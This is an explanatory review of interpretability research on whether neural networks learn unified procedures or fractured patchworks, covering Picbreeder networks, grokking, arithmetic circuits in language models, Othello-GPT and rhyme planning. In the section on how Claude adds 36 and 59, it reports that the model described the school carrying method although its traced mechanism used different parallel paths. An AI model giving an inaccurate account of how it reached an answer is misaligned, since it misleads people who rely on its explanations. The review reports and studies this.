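Another objection is that the copy might be orderly along directions that combine many units, as Braun and colleagues' matrix Q illustrates, so that individual units wouldn't show it. Kumar and colleagues checked this in two ways. First they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and drew an image for each direction. These images were slightly more orderly than those of the copy's individual units but much less orderly than the evolved network's. Then they changed whole columns of weights in random directions, which amounts to varying a single weight in a randomly rotated version of the network. The evolved network still produced sensible, symmetric variations, while the copy still produced distortions.

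These checks are better evidence about symmetry than about separate parts. If every unit in a layer has equal activations at mirror-image pixels, so does every weighted sum of those units, so no rotation can turn a layer with asymmetric units into a fully symmetric one. But a layer could represent the eyes and the mouth in separate directions, and a random direction would almost never line up with either. The copy might therefore separate the parts more than the checks revealed.

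Kumar and colleagues accept that people's liking for symmetry is part of the explanation, since visitors who picked symmetric patterns early gave later pictures something to build on. The visitors never saw inside the networks, but their choices may still have shaped the internal structure. NEAT made new pictures by changing weights at random, and visitors kept the ones that still looked good. A weight sweep also changes a weight and checks whether the picture still looks good. The evolved networks had therefore passed many rounds of nearly the same test, while SGD's training never tested the copy this way. The two networks do respond differently, but that is less surprising than it first appears.

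The choice of picture may help the evolved network too. A small network of sine waves and bell curves can produce the skull, so a compact solution exists. A photograph of a skull might have no such solution. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Stanley gave NEAT the explicit goal of reproducing Picbreeder pictures, without people choosing images along the way. The resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals. So neither NEAT nor an easily compressed picture guarantees a tidy network, although the comparison measured size, which is only weak evidence about organisation. A different kind of SGD might still do better. Kumar and colleagues list regularisation, which adds a penalty during training to discourage needless complexity, among the remedies still to be tested.

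The training data are a bigger obstacle to applying the result to large models. The SGD copy trained on every pixel of one picture, so it never had to predict anything new. Storing the symmetry once would not have lowered its error, just as p and q fit the V equally well. A network that trained on thousands of different skulls and then had to fill in the missing half of an unfamiliar one would benefit from using symmetry. Kumar and colleagues agree that a network might switch from fractured to unified if it had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions. But they think it might instead become more fractured as its error fell, and they leave the experiment to others. Their main reply is that examples will always be scarce at the frontiers of knowledge, where people most want AI to be useful. That may be true, but it narrows their claim from training in general to subjects with little data.

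### From a skull to a language model

Kumar and colleagues treat the skull as a metaphor for everything a language model can do, with each pixel standing for a prompt and its colour for the reply. A model might reply well to every prompt and still be a patchwork inside. The skull shows that this is possible in principle, but a language model is trained and built differently. It can't train on every possible prompt, so it has to respond sensibly to new ones. A transformer also has some built-in reuse that the skull network lacked, because it applies the same weights at every position in a text. Kumar and colleagues say that design features like these could reduce or worsen fracture.

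Their first evidence from a language model comes from GPT-3. When they told it that they had 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers and asked how many things they had, it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When they asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it was wrong in all three trials, and the answer they print is 10. Addition shouldn't depend on what you are adding, so they conclude that GPT-3 used different procedures for the two questions, and they call this clear evidence of FER.

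Six replies can't establish that much. The network could have used the same adding circuit for both questions if another part of it had passed the circuit a wrong number in the second. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could find the units that add up the pencils and pens, alter them, and see whether the total for the chickens also changes. Kumar and colleagues tested only the output, although their skull experiment shows why output is a poor guide to internal organisation.

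GPT-4 answers the chicken problem correctly. Kumar and colleagues admit that this doesn't show whether it has one procedure for adding all kinds of things or just more special-case procedures. Elsewhere in the paper they are less careful and say that GPT-4 seems to have unified its ways of adding, but their evidence doesn't favour that explanation over the other. The same uncertainty makes their hypothesis hard to refute from outputs alone, because they count failures as signs of fracture but don't count successes as evidence against it.

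They also tested GPT-4o, a later model. It could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list, but not the words in those positions in a sentence. In one attempt it changed "I am" to "You were", altering a word it should have left alone, apparently to keep the grammar correct. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as entanglement between grammar and following instructions. GPT-4o's image generator could also draw a man with an extra thumb but not an ape with one. They argue that because the generator can add a thumb to a man, it must have failed to apply a general skill to the ape. But it might have one method for adding thumbs and represent ape hands poorly. Asking it to draw an ordinary ape's hand would help distinguish these explanations, but they don't report doing so. Their better evidence for patchworks in language models comes from other groups' work on circuits for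 arithmetic and the board game Othello.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is the order in which language models learn. Children learn to count before they study calculus, while a model is trained on both at the same time. It may need some arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic well in general, and so develop a separate version. Nobody could put all of human knowledge in the right order by hand. It isn't obvious, for example, whether toasters should come before ovens. Kumar and colleagues suggest that people partly solve the problem by ignoring what they aren't ready to learn and reorganising what they know later. They ran no experiment that varied the order, so this is still a conjecture.

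Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, propose a compromise: language models are well organised on subjects with plenty of training text and fractured on the rest. As evidence of good organisation, they cite the orderly arrangements of activations that other groups have found for counting, colours and days of the week. They support the claim of fracturing with work by Dong and colleagues (2026), in which GPT-5's ability to follow instructions fell by 18.3% after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. Researchers could test the compromise by comparing the circuits for common and rare subjects within one model.

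### Replacing the people with AI agents

If people's taste produced the order inside the skull network, removing people from the process should affect that order. Earle, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, rebuilt Picbreeder and had vision-language models, which process both images and text, choose the pictures without a set target. Each agent could start afresh or continue from a published picture. It chose parents from sets of 15 pictures for 20 generations, then titled and published one picture. The researchers compared the results with 9,758 published pictures from the original site.

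The agents produced recognisable objects but tended to return to the same kinds of image. Populations of agents with varied personalities explored more widely, and some came close to the human archive's range of subjects. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, describes the network behind a skull that the agents evolved. When the researchers disturbed this network, the picture changed smoothly. The network was less fractured than that of a skull produced by gradient descent, but its parts were less cleanly separated than those of the human-bred skull's network.

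This suggests that breeding without a target helps even when no person does the choosing. Human taste may still play a part, because vision-language models learn from pictures and descriptions that people made. The evidence also comes from only one skull. Since the agents had no target, they didn't reproduce the skull that people had bred, so this comparison is less informative than the original experiment, in which the networks had identical outputs.

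### Training a network to have regular activations

Breeding pictures by hand isn't a practical way to train a large model, so Sheppard and colleagues tried to get better organisation from gradient descent by adding a second goal. Their method uses an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it as closely as it can. They call this autoencoder a **unified factored organizer**, or UFO. It can rebuild a regular pattern from very few numbers but not an irregular one, so its errors indicate how irregular the main network's activations are.

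One version works on single units. The program lists a unit's activations over all n examples in a batch, then rescales the list to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Call the list for the kth unit rₖ and the autoencoder's reconstruction r̂ₖ. With K units, the average squared error is

L_aux = (1/Kn) Σₖ ‖r̂ₖ − rₖ‖²

and the main network trains to minimise

L = L_task + λ(t)·L_aux

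where L_task is the usual error on the task and λ(t) sets how much regularity counts at training step t. The weighting λ starts at zero, so that the network can begin learning its task, and then rises to a fixed level. Because of the rescaling, the network can't reduce the penalty just by making all its activations smaller. It has to change their pattern. The autoencoder trains too, but only on the values it already reconstructs best. Otherwise it would gradually adapt to the irregular activations and stop penalising them.

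A second version lists the activations of a whole layer on one example. This suits large data sets better because the list doesn't grow with the number of examples. Both versions can also work on a transformer's attention.

Sheppard and colleagues first trained networks to draw the Picbreeder butterfly. With a UFO, hidden units were more likely to be symmetric and to show recognisable features of the butterfly, but the butterfly's body was drawn slightly worse. The results varied with the random starting weights, and some runs drew the whole butterfly badly. Even without a UFO, some units captured part of the butterfly's symmetry.

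More regular activations don't necessarily form a unified factored representation. The network with the single-unit version had many redundant units, and Kumar and colleagues count redundancy as part of fracture. They had also warned that compression alone isn't enough, since the shortest description of a skull might have no separate control for winking. A UFO rewards compression and can encourage separate controls only indirectly.

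The numerical evidence comes from **grokking**, in which a network fits its training examples early and generalises to new ones much later. The task was division modulo 97, which uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96 and starts again at 0 after 96. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which counts as 1. Sheppard and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on half of the 9,312 possible problems and tested it on the rest. In one run without a UFO, the transformer got 99% of the training problems right in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to do as well on the test problems.

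The table shows the median number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems, over eight runs with different random seeds. Weight decay is a standard technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and is known to speed up grokking. Runs with weight decay lasted at most 150,000 steps, and runs without it at most 4 million.

| What the UFO reconstructs | Steps with weight decay | Runs that grokked | Steps without weight decay | Runs that grokked |
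|---|---|---|---|---|
| No UFO | 98,000 | 8 of 8 | 1,255,000 | 8 of 8 |
| One unit's activations across problems | 48,000 | 7 of 8 | No median | 1 of 8 |
| One attention link across problems | 8,000 | 8 of 8 | 11,000 | 6 of 8 |
| One layer's activations on one problem | 31,000 | 8 of 8 | 66,000 | 8 of 8 |
| One layer's attention on one problem | 13,000 | 8 of 8 | 16,000 | 8 of 8 |

The best UFO led to grokking about 12 times as fast as weight decay alone. Without weight decay, the best one was 114 times as fast as plain training, though two of its eight runs never grokked.

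These figures are in steps, and each step takes more computing with a UFO because there is a second network to run and train. The comparison with weight decay may also overstate the method's advantage. Sheppard and colleagues tuned the UFO settings by trial and error but used only one strength of weight decay, partly because it made the transformer grok reliably at around 100,000 steps. In a control experiment, an untrained autoencoder with random weights still made grokking 2.4 to 3 times as fast in the two versions that work on whole layers. Some of the gain therefore comes from squeezing the activations through a narrow layer, even if the autoencoder has learned nothing about regularity.

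All eight baseline runs, which used plain training, eventually solved nearly all the unseen problems, so gradient descent can reach a general solution without a UFO, at least on a small task with exact rules. That counts against any version of the FER hypothesis in which fracture is inevitable, though Kumar and colleagues don't claim that it is.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) looked for a practical benefit of good organisation. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on something new. They argue that entanglement causes much of it, because training on some inputs changes parts of the network that also serve other inputs, and so damages its behaviour on those. In a unified network, the same training can produce a coordinated change across all inputs, as raising w did with both arms of the V.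 They report that well-organised networks resist forgetting without any change to the training method, and that training new networks to imitate the representations of well-organised ones also reduces forgetting. If this holds up, two networks with the same output can respond differently to further training, which matters more to a developer than how tidy their units look.

### Tests by other groups

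Most of this evidence comes from one circle of researchers. Joel Lehman and Stanley co-wrote the original paper, the UFO paper and the forgetting paper, and Akarsh Kumar worked on the original and the version with AI agents. The networks are tiny, and nobody has yet trained a large language model with a UFO.

*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) shares no authors with any of these papers. It also studies networks that draw pictures, and examines when gradient descent finds a solution that builds the whole from reusable parts. Gradient descent found such a solution only in certain sparse networks (those with many connections missing), and only within a narrow range of depths that depended on the target. Which connections remained mattered more than how many. In all other cases, gradient descent found a fractured solution.

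This supports the claim that fracture is common in small picture-drawing networks, but suggests that more of it comes from their layout. Kumar and colleagues used SGD to train a densely connected network of a single depth for each picture. That network could represent the evolved solution, but its extra connections may have made the solution hard to find. Removing those connections doesn't fully solve the problem, since SGD got stuck all three times on the skull's original sparse network.

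Do and colleagues also offer a rule for predicting the best depth and a method for finding useful connections by removing others according to how similar their patterns are. Researchers could use either one to test the FER hypothesis on networks where gradient descent has a fair chance of succeeding.

Kevin Xu tried to address the lack of a score in his undergraduate thesis at the University of Texas at Austin (2026). Sheppard and colleagues say he applied image-analysis techniques such as total variation to the activations of these networks. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is high for the fine ripples in the SGD skull and low for smooth shapes. It is easy to calculate and doesn't depend on human judgment, but it measures smoothness rather than fracture. It would give a bad score to a neat set of narrow stripes and a good score to a fractured network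 that drew the left and right halves of a skull with separate, smooth units.

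## Do networks learn general procedures or many local rules?

Pictures of units and smoothness scores can suggest that a network is a patchwork, but researchers have to trace its computation to learn what it computes. They have done this most thoroughly for arithmetic. A language model that answers 36 + 59 correctly might use something like an addition table, the method taught in school, or something in between. Several groups have studied how models add, sometimes in the same models, and they describe their findings differently.

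### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four language models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They gave each model short addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 − 68 =". To find which parts of a model affected its answer, they replaced one part's activations with those from a different problem and measured how far the model's prediction moved towards that problem's answer.

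A few attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produced the answer. When the researchers kept only these parts and held everything else at its average activation, the model retained about 96% of its performance.

They then examined single neurons, the hidden units of the MLPs. In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, were enough. Many of them followed a rule that a person can recognise. One neuron is strongly active on subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to a pattern in one of the inputs, such as an even first number. For 226 − 68, several rules each raise the score of 158 slightly, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer. Nikankin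 and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or rules of thumb.

An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. About half a million addition problems have inputs and answers between 0 and 1,000, so the model has far fewer rules than a table of those problems would have entries. But it has far more rules than the method taught in school, and its rules don't work in sequence like the steps of a procedure.

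To test whether the network relies on these rules for its answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on the problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Some accuracy remained, partly because other rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when they switched off neurons from several of the rules that apply to a given problem than when they switched off the same number from rules that don't apply.

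The problems the model got wrong had more applicable rules, on average, than the ones it got right, but those rules gave the correct answer slightly less support in total. Some neurons also stayed inactive on a few of the problems their rule should have covered.

Pythia's developers published copies of the model from different stages of training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether the rules had replaced an earlier method. They found no sign of one. The rules were already responsible for most of the accuracy of the earliest copy that could do arithmetic well, and more of the final rules appeared as training went on.

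The 91% figure depends on how strictly you match neurons to rules. People chose the categories, and a neuron qualified if the problems that activated it met a 60% threshold for overlap with the ones its rule predicts. A neuron could still do something else as well, or many neurons could be parts of a larger pattern that none of the categories describes.

### A network that adds by rotation

The best example of a general procedure comes from a much smaller network. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, Freeborn (2026) describes work by Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) on a transformer that learned modular addition. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 5 is 3, because the count starts again after 12. The transformer was trained on some of the possible sums and at first memorised them. Much later in training, it began to get nearly all the others right, a change known as grokking.

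After that change, the transformer added by combining rotations. To see how this works with 12 hours, give each number n an angle of 30n degrees. Then 10 is at 300° and 5 is at 150°. The network never handles angles directly. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle:

10 → (cos 300°, sin 300°) = (0.5, −0.87)

5 → (cos 150°, sin 150°) = (−0.87, 0.5)

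Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates for the sum of the angles:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = (0.5)(−0.87) − (−0.87)(0.5) = 0

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = (−0.87)(−0.87) + (0.5)(0.5) ≈ 1

The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is the angle for 3. The final step is to give every possible answer c a score that is highest when c is at the right angle:

score(c) = cos(30° × (a + b − c))

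For 10 + 5, the answer 3 scores 1, while 2 and 4 each score 0.87. A small error could change which answer scores highest, so it helps to use a second circle on which each number moves five times as far round. There, 3 again scores 1, but 2 and 4 score −0.87. When you add the scores from both circles, 3 has a total of 2 and no other answer has more than 1.

The same steps work for all 144 pairs of hours, not just 10 and 5. Nanda and colleagues found evidence for this method when they used Fourier analysis to split the network's scores into waves of different periods. The network relied on a few waves, whereas one that had memorised each sum separately would have produced a scattered mixture.

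Even on this task, training doesn't always lead to the same procedure. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong and colleagues found that some small transformers use a different method, the Pizza, instead of the one described above, which they called the Clock. The Pizza finds the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle and doubles its angle. For 10 + 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 225°, which doubles to 450°. That is the same as 90°, or 3. For 1 + 2, the midpoint lies at 45°, which also doubles to 90°. The method is weak when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint is then close to the centre and hardly has a direction.

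Each method uses a single mechanism for every sum, so both count as well organised. Knowing that a network uses circles is not enough to determine which method it runs.

### Circles inside language models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. Nikankin and colleagues had studied two of these models and a close relative of the third. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the models on all 10,000 sums in the addition table for two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98%.

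Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that each model represents a number a by nine quantities: a itself, plus a cosine and a sine for each of four circles, on which the numbers repeat after 2, 5, 10 and 100. In symbols,

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

where h(a) is the activation vector for the number, the Ts are the four periods, and C is a matrix they fitted to the model. With one circle, the points would form a helix, like a spring, and they use the same word for the version with four. The circle of period 2 separates odd from even numbers. The circle of period 10 encodes the last digit, and the circle of period 100 gives a rough idea of size.

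To test whether a model uses this structure, they gave it a sum with the wrong first number, such as 12 + 59 instead of 36 + 59. They overwrote the activations for 12 with the nine-quantity version of 36 and measured how much the score of 95, the right answer to 36 + 59, went up. For comparison, they inserted the real activations for 36, and a version that kept only the nine directions along which activations vary most. The table shows the largest increase at any layer of GPT-J.

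| Task | Real activations | Helix | Nine directions of greatest variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a divided by 5, ignoring the remainder | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix recovers most of the effect. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no causal effect, so this result isn't just due to the formula's flexibility. On the other three tasks, the helix does worse than the general-purpose comparison, so GPT-J probably also represents numbers in some way that the helix leaves out.

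In GPT-J, a few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into a score for each answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate the step that makes the new helix. They suspect the model uses the trigonometric identities above, and say that Nanda and colleagues couldn't isolate this step in the small transformer either.

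Nikankin and colleagues' description of GPT-J as a bag of heuristics and Kantamneni and Tegmark's description of it as a clock are more compatible than they sound. A neuron that responds to a wave of period 2 is active for even numbers and inactive for odd ones, which Nikankin and colleagues would count as a rule about even numbers. A neuron that responds to the circle of period 100 will respond most strongly to a range of values. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the important neurons in GPT-J do respond in waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Many of the "unrelated" rules may therefore be based on the same few circles.

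Researchers still dispute whether the model assembles the answer in one place before the rules act on it. Kantamneni and Tegmark have direct evidence that it does. At some layers, nine quantities that describe only the sum a + b reproduced the effect of the last position's activations better than the 27 directions of greatest variation. But their account is also incomplete. When they replaced the inputs to the most important neurons with their fitted waves, the model kept about three quarters of its performance. The helix for a + b also had less effect in Llama, the most accurate of the three models. They allow that the Clock may be one of several methods working together. Nikankin and colleagues regard such waves as one part of a more complicated mechanism. They also studied multiplication and division, where the helix works less well.

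Frequent mistakes don't prove that a network relies on many local rules, because a general method can also give wrong answers. If GPT-J does use the Clock, for example, noise in its circles could give a neighbouring number the highest score, which would explain why it gets about a fifth of the sums wrong.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that named the capital of the state containing Dallas, splits this sum into two parts. To follow such a computation, researchers draw an **attribution graph**, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others on the way to one particular output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one:

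1. They train a stand-in for the model's MLPs, like the one in the Dallas experiment. Only about a hundred of its features are active for each token.
2. For the prompt they want to study, they hold the model's attention fixed and add a correction wherever the stand-in differs from the original. The two now give exactly the same output on that prompt.
3. They draw an arrow from each active feature to every later feature it influences. The strength of an arrow is the first feature's activation multiplied by the weight between the two.
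4. They remove the features that contribute least. This typically leaves a tenth of them, which still account for about 80% of the behaviour.
5. They change the features in the original model and check that the effects match the graph.

The last step matters because a stand-in can give the right output by a different method. The graphs also don't explain why attention moves information from one token to another, although they include the information it moves.

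Lindsey and colleagues found two paths for computing 36 + 59. One estimates the size of the answer. Features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to one for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit exactly. A feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to one for a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

This replaces carrying. The estimate only needs to be less than five away from the true sum to identify it, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart. The two paths resemble the circles in the smaller models, where a circle with a period of 10 gives the last digit and one with a period of 100 gives the rough size, although Lindsey and colleagues traced features rather than circles.

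When asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. The graph for the original answer shows no such steps. The model learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote, but it learned a separate mechanism for adding. Someone who relied on its explanation would be wrong about the procedure it used.

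The feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 had many other uses. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes had started at minute 6, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the model's predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

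This experiment comes much closer to testing how the network is organised than the questions about pencils and chickens that Kumar and colleagues put to GPT-3. The researchers found one component doing the same job in very different texts, and they changed the answer by changing that component. The component stores part of the addition table, but people who use the school method have memorised that part too. The evidence is still limited to a few selected successes.

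These language models all date from 2021 to 2024. Other models may add differently because they are larger or because they split numbers into tokens differently. GPT-J and its contemporaries in these experiments treat a number such as 158 as one token. Gemma-2-9B splits numbers into single digits, and Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that it must need further steps to combine the digits.

### A board that nobody showed the network

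Othello is a two-player game on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's pieces between the new piece and another of the player's own, and the trapped pieces then change sides. Othello-GPT is a transformer with eight layers and 25 million parameters, trained only on lists of random legal moves, without the rules or a picture of the board. Even so, its top prediction for the next move is illegal only about 0.01% of the time.

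Kenneth Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that the state of the board could be read from the network's activations. They needed a non-linear probe, which can do some computing of its own, because linear probes, which only take weighted sums of activations, failed. Neel Nanda (2023), in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, found that a linear probe works if it is trained to predict whether each square holds a piece belonging to the player whose turn it is, instead of whether the piece is black or white. The earlier linear probes failed because the network doesn't represent the colours in a way that stays fixed from one turn to the next.

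The network uses this board to choose its moves. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, altered the activations along the directions that linear probes found, so that the network represented a different position. Its predictions changed almost perfectly to moves legal on the altered board. The board therefore passes the tests for amount and use.

Nikankin and colleagues compare their results with a 2024 investigation of Othello-GPT, which found that the network seems to work out the state of the board by applying many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board. One of them is roughly "if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 aren't empty, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent". This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. Other neurons detect arrangements that make a particular move legal.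 The investigation found neurons in three of the layers that recognise about three quarters of the 1,036 such arrangements almost without error.

The evidence that these neurons affect the network's predictions is weaker than the evidence that they exist. Switching them off in the middle layers lowered the probability of the move they support by only about 1.5% on average. The researchers called the bag of heuristics their best guess and couldn't rule out that a compact procedure runs alongside it.

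Othello-GPT's architecture also makes it hard to use the procedure a person would, which is to update the board after every move. That takes up to 60 steps, each depending on the one before. The network has only eight layers, and it can't send a board worked out in a late layer back to an early layer to help with the next move. It has to do much of the work in parallel, and a parallel version of almost any procedure looks like many small local checks. Unrolling the loops of an ordinary program for finding legal moves would give one set of checks per square, and someone who saw only the checks might not guess that a few lines of code had generated them.

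Othello-GPT therefore has a single representation of the board, which its later layers rely on, but it apparently produces that representation with many separate rules. Calling the whole network either unified or fractured would leave out one of these findings.

### Predicting an orbit without the law behind it

A network can also have a tidy internal rule that isn't the one a scientist would want. *Epicycles All The Way Down* (Krishnan, 2025) discusses *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), in which models learned to predict the orbits of planets from observations, but did so by approximation, without recovering the law that produces the orbits.

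A network can predict a planet's motion accurately without representing Newton's law of gravity. If a planet moves in a circle and takes 12 months to go round, the network could predict its position indefinitely by adding 30 degrees a month. To find out whether it had learned the law or only this rule, you would have to test it on a case the rule doesn't cover. For example, if the star had twice the mass and the planet stayed at the same distance, Newton's law implies that an orbit would take 12/√2, or about 8.5 months. The rule would still give 12 months, and it provides no way to correct that answer because it doesn't take the star's mass into account.

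Krishnan compares such models to astronomy before Newton, which predicted the planets well by adding small circles (epicycles) to larger ones. He thinks this is natural, because many different programs can produce the same data and training only has to find one. He also accepts that networks favour some programs over others, and thinks that next-token prediction has often led to the right one.

The planet example shows that a model can fail to recover a law without being fractured. Adding 30 degrees a month is a unified rule because it works at every point of the orbit, but it is too shallow to apply to a different star. A bag of heuristics has the opposite weakness if its rules capture something true about each case but are unrelated to one another.

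### Is patchwork the default?

Freeborn, a philosopher, tries to explain why only some networks learn a general procedure. In a companion paper, *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), he argues that a system can understand part of the world if it has an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable predictions. Memorising the data doesn't count, because it doesn't compress them. By this standard, he thinks many networks understand their subjects, but in a fractured way, with separate pieces that each work in their own area.

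Freeborn gives three reasons why fracture should be common:

- Patchwork solutions are available. A large network has room to fit its data in many ways, and Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that image classifiers could even memorise random labels.
- Training finds them early. Gradient descent makes small adjustments, so it is easier to fix one group of cases than to discover that many groups obey the same rule.
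- They are stable. Once a patchwork gives the right answers on the training data, the error is as low as it would be with a unified solution, so nothing pushes the network to reorganise.

Freeborn names two conditions for a network to learn one general procedure instead of many local rules. Training must keep pushing the network towards simpler solutions, as weight decay does, and the subject must have a simple regularity that the network can represent. He more tentatively adds a third condition, that the input format must preserve this regularity. The small transformer that learned modular addition met all three. Freeborn argues that language models don't meet them for arithmetic, and so end up with a bag of heuristics.

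One weakness of his comparison is the claim that the small transformer would go on memorising indefinitely without weight decay. Sheppard and colleagues' plain runs all generalised without it on a similar task, though they took about 13 times as long. Pressure towards simplicity seems to speed up unification there without being strictly necessary.

Freeborn also attributes the heuristics partly to language models splitting numbers into several tokens, but Nikankin and colleagues chose problems in which every number was a single token, as in the small transformer, and still found heuristics. Freeborn relies on their description of arithmetic in language models without discussing Kantamneni and Tegmark's. If GPT-J and Pythia add with a version of the Clock, which they learned from ordinary text with no special pressure on arithmetic, then the models he uses to illustrate patchwork are also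 evidence that unification can happen without his conditions.

The argument about stability fits language models poorly because it depends on the patchwork already giving the right answers. GPT-J gets a fifth of two-digit sums wrong, so a better method would have lowered its error, though only slightly, since sums are a tiny share of its training text. Its heuristics may have persisted because that gain was so small, or because better methods are hard to find.

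Freeborn supports the claim that patchworks are available by noting that ReLU networks build any curved surface out of flat pieces. This proves little, because it holds for every ReLU network, including any that has learned a perfectly general rule. The V-shaped graph, for instance, is made of two flat pieces even when a single weight controls both arms. Freeborn concedes that local computations can track real structure if they are coherently organised.

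The claim that networks learn patchworks of local rules early in training has the best support. Pythia had its heuristics from the first stage at which it could do arithmetic, and the small transformer memorised before it generalised. Do and colleagues' picture-drawing networks, most of which ended up fractured, are also consistent with this. It is reasonable to call patchworks the "default" in the sense that networks learn them first, but nobody has traced enough mechanisms in large models to say what proportion remain patchworks.

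Freeborn also concludes that larger networks alone won't solve the problem, because "a larger patchwork is still a patchwork." That follows only if the extra capacity goes into more pieces. But Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku with a smaller model and found that the larger one shared more features between a text and its translation. The two models may differ in more than size, so this doesn't settle the matter.

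### When are heuristics a defect?

People use heuristics too. Someone adding 36 and 59 in their head might add 60 and take away 1, and few adults work through the school method for 25 + 25. Experienced doctors and chess players recognise familiar situations without reasoning from first principles. It would be odd to call a network simple or shallow just because it also uses heuristics.

But people can usually fall back on a slower method. Krishnan recalls that he roughly broke even at poker when he played by feel, learning only from wins and losses, and that he got better when he combined his hunches with an explicit calculation of the odds. Similarly, a person who doubts a quick answer to 36 + 59 can check it on paper. GPT-J can't do this within a single pass through the network, although a model that writes out its working or runs a program can carry out the school method one step at a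 time.

Whether a set of heuristics is a defect also depends on what connects them. Freeborn borrows a test from the philosopher Ioannis Votsis, who calls a theory "monstrous" if evidence for one part of it doesn't support the rest. A correct answer to 7 + 5 is evidence that a model will get 8 + 5 right if it uses the Clock, because the same circles produce both answers, but not if it uses the addition table. A bag of heuristics falls in between. If the rule for answers between 150 and 180 works on one problem, it will probably work on others in that range, but that is no reason to trust the model's answers around 400.

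Whether a network learns general procedures or many local rules affects how much testing a developer needs to do and how easy it is to fix a mistake. If one component adds numbers ending in 6 and 9 in sums, tables and citations, correcting it corrects all of them, but if each context has its own rule, the developer has to find every one. Nikankin and colleagues suspect that better arithmetic would require changes to how models are built and trained, because adjusting a trained model's activations leaves the same rules in place.

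## What structure has been found that the output does not show?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it left out the two parallel paths it had used. Output can therefore show less structure than a model has, as well as more. Researchers have found other cases in which a language model computes something well before writing it, or never writes it. The evidence is strongest where changing the hidden structure also changed the model's behaviour.

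### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit". The couplet alone does not show this, because a model that produces one token at a time could also improvise, starting the second line and picking a rhyme only at the end, which is what the researchers had expected to find.

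The planned word also shaped the words leading up to it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison, and when the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a different lead-in that suited "habit". Intervening on these features changed the ending only when done at the line break.

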